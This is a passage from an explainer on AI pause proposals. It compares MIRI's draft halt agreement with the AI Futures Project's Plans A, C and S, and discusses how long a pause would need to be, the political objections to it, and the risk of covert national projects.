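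The length of the halt shows how far MIRI has moved from the 2017 formula. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American and Chinese pause without global enforcement would last a couple of years before another country caught up. A two-year lead would meet or nearly meet the Arbital requirement for any T, but they think it is too short. They write that even a five-year pause might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard alignment is and governments would also need years to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power. Yudkowsky's 24 months was a minimum, so the two positions are consistent. But if MIRI is now right about the difficulty of alignment, the gaps between companies hardly matter, because no lead that anyone has had or is likely to get would be long enough.

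A shorter pause could work if AI systems did the alignment research, as Plan C's supporters hope. Scher and colleagues concede that such a plan might succeed if a company far more careful than today's carried it out. But they think it would be an irresponsible gamble, because early AGIs might be too weak to solve alignment and stronger ones might be too dangerous to rely on. A government that thought the plan was likely to succeed would have much less reason to accept a halt lasting decades.

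The other objections are mostly political. Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the will to sign, and that the agreement would require the United States to give up its lead, impose costs on industry and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think private control of a superintelligence by a handful of people would be worse. For governments not ready to sign, they propose starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement.

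The AI Futures Project recommends the shorter Plan A partly because it expects any slowdown agreement to collapse eventually, and it wants to use the time before then to get alignment research ahead of other AI research. It describes a longer halt, Plan S, as a serious proposal that might even be better. In the comments on *AI 2040*, one reader argued that the main danger is an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware, and called for restrictions on publishing AI research. Another pointed out that if both governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it in secret, and inspecting data centres would no longer protect either of them.

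MIRI's draft agreement faces the same danger. MIRI expects the greatest threats to come from countries that never join and from members that run covert projects. It writes that leaders may eventually have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.
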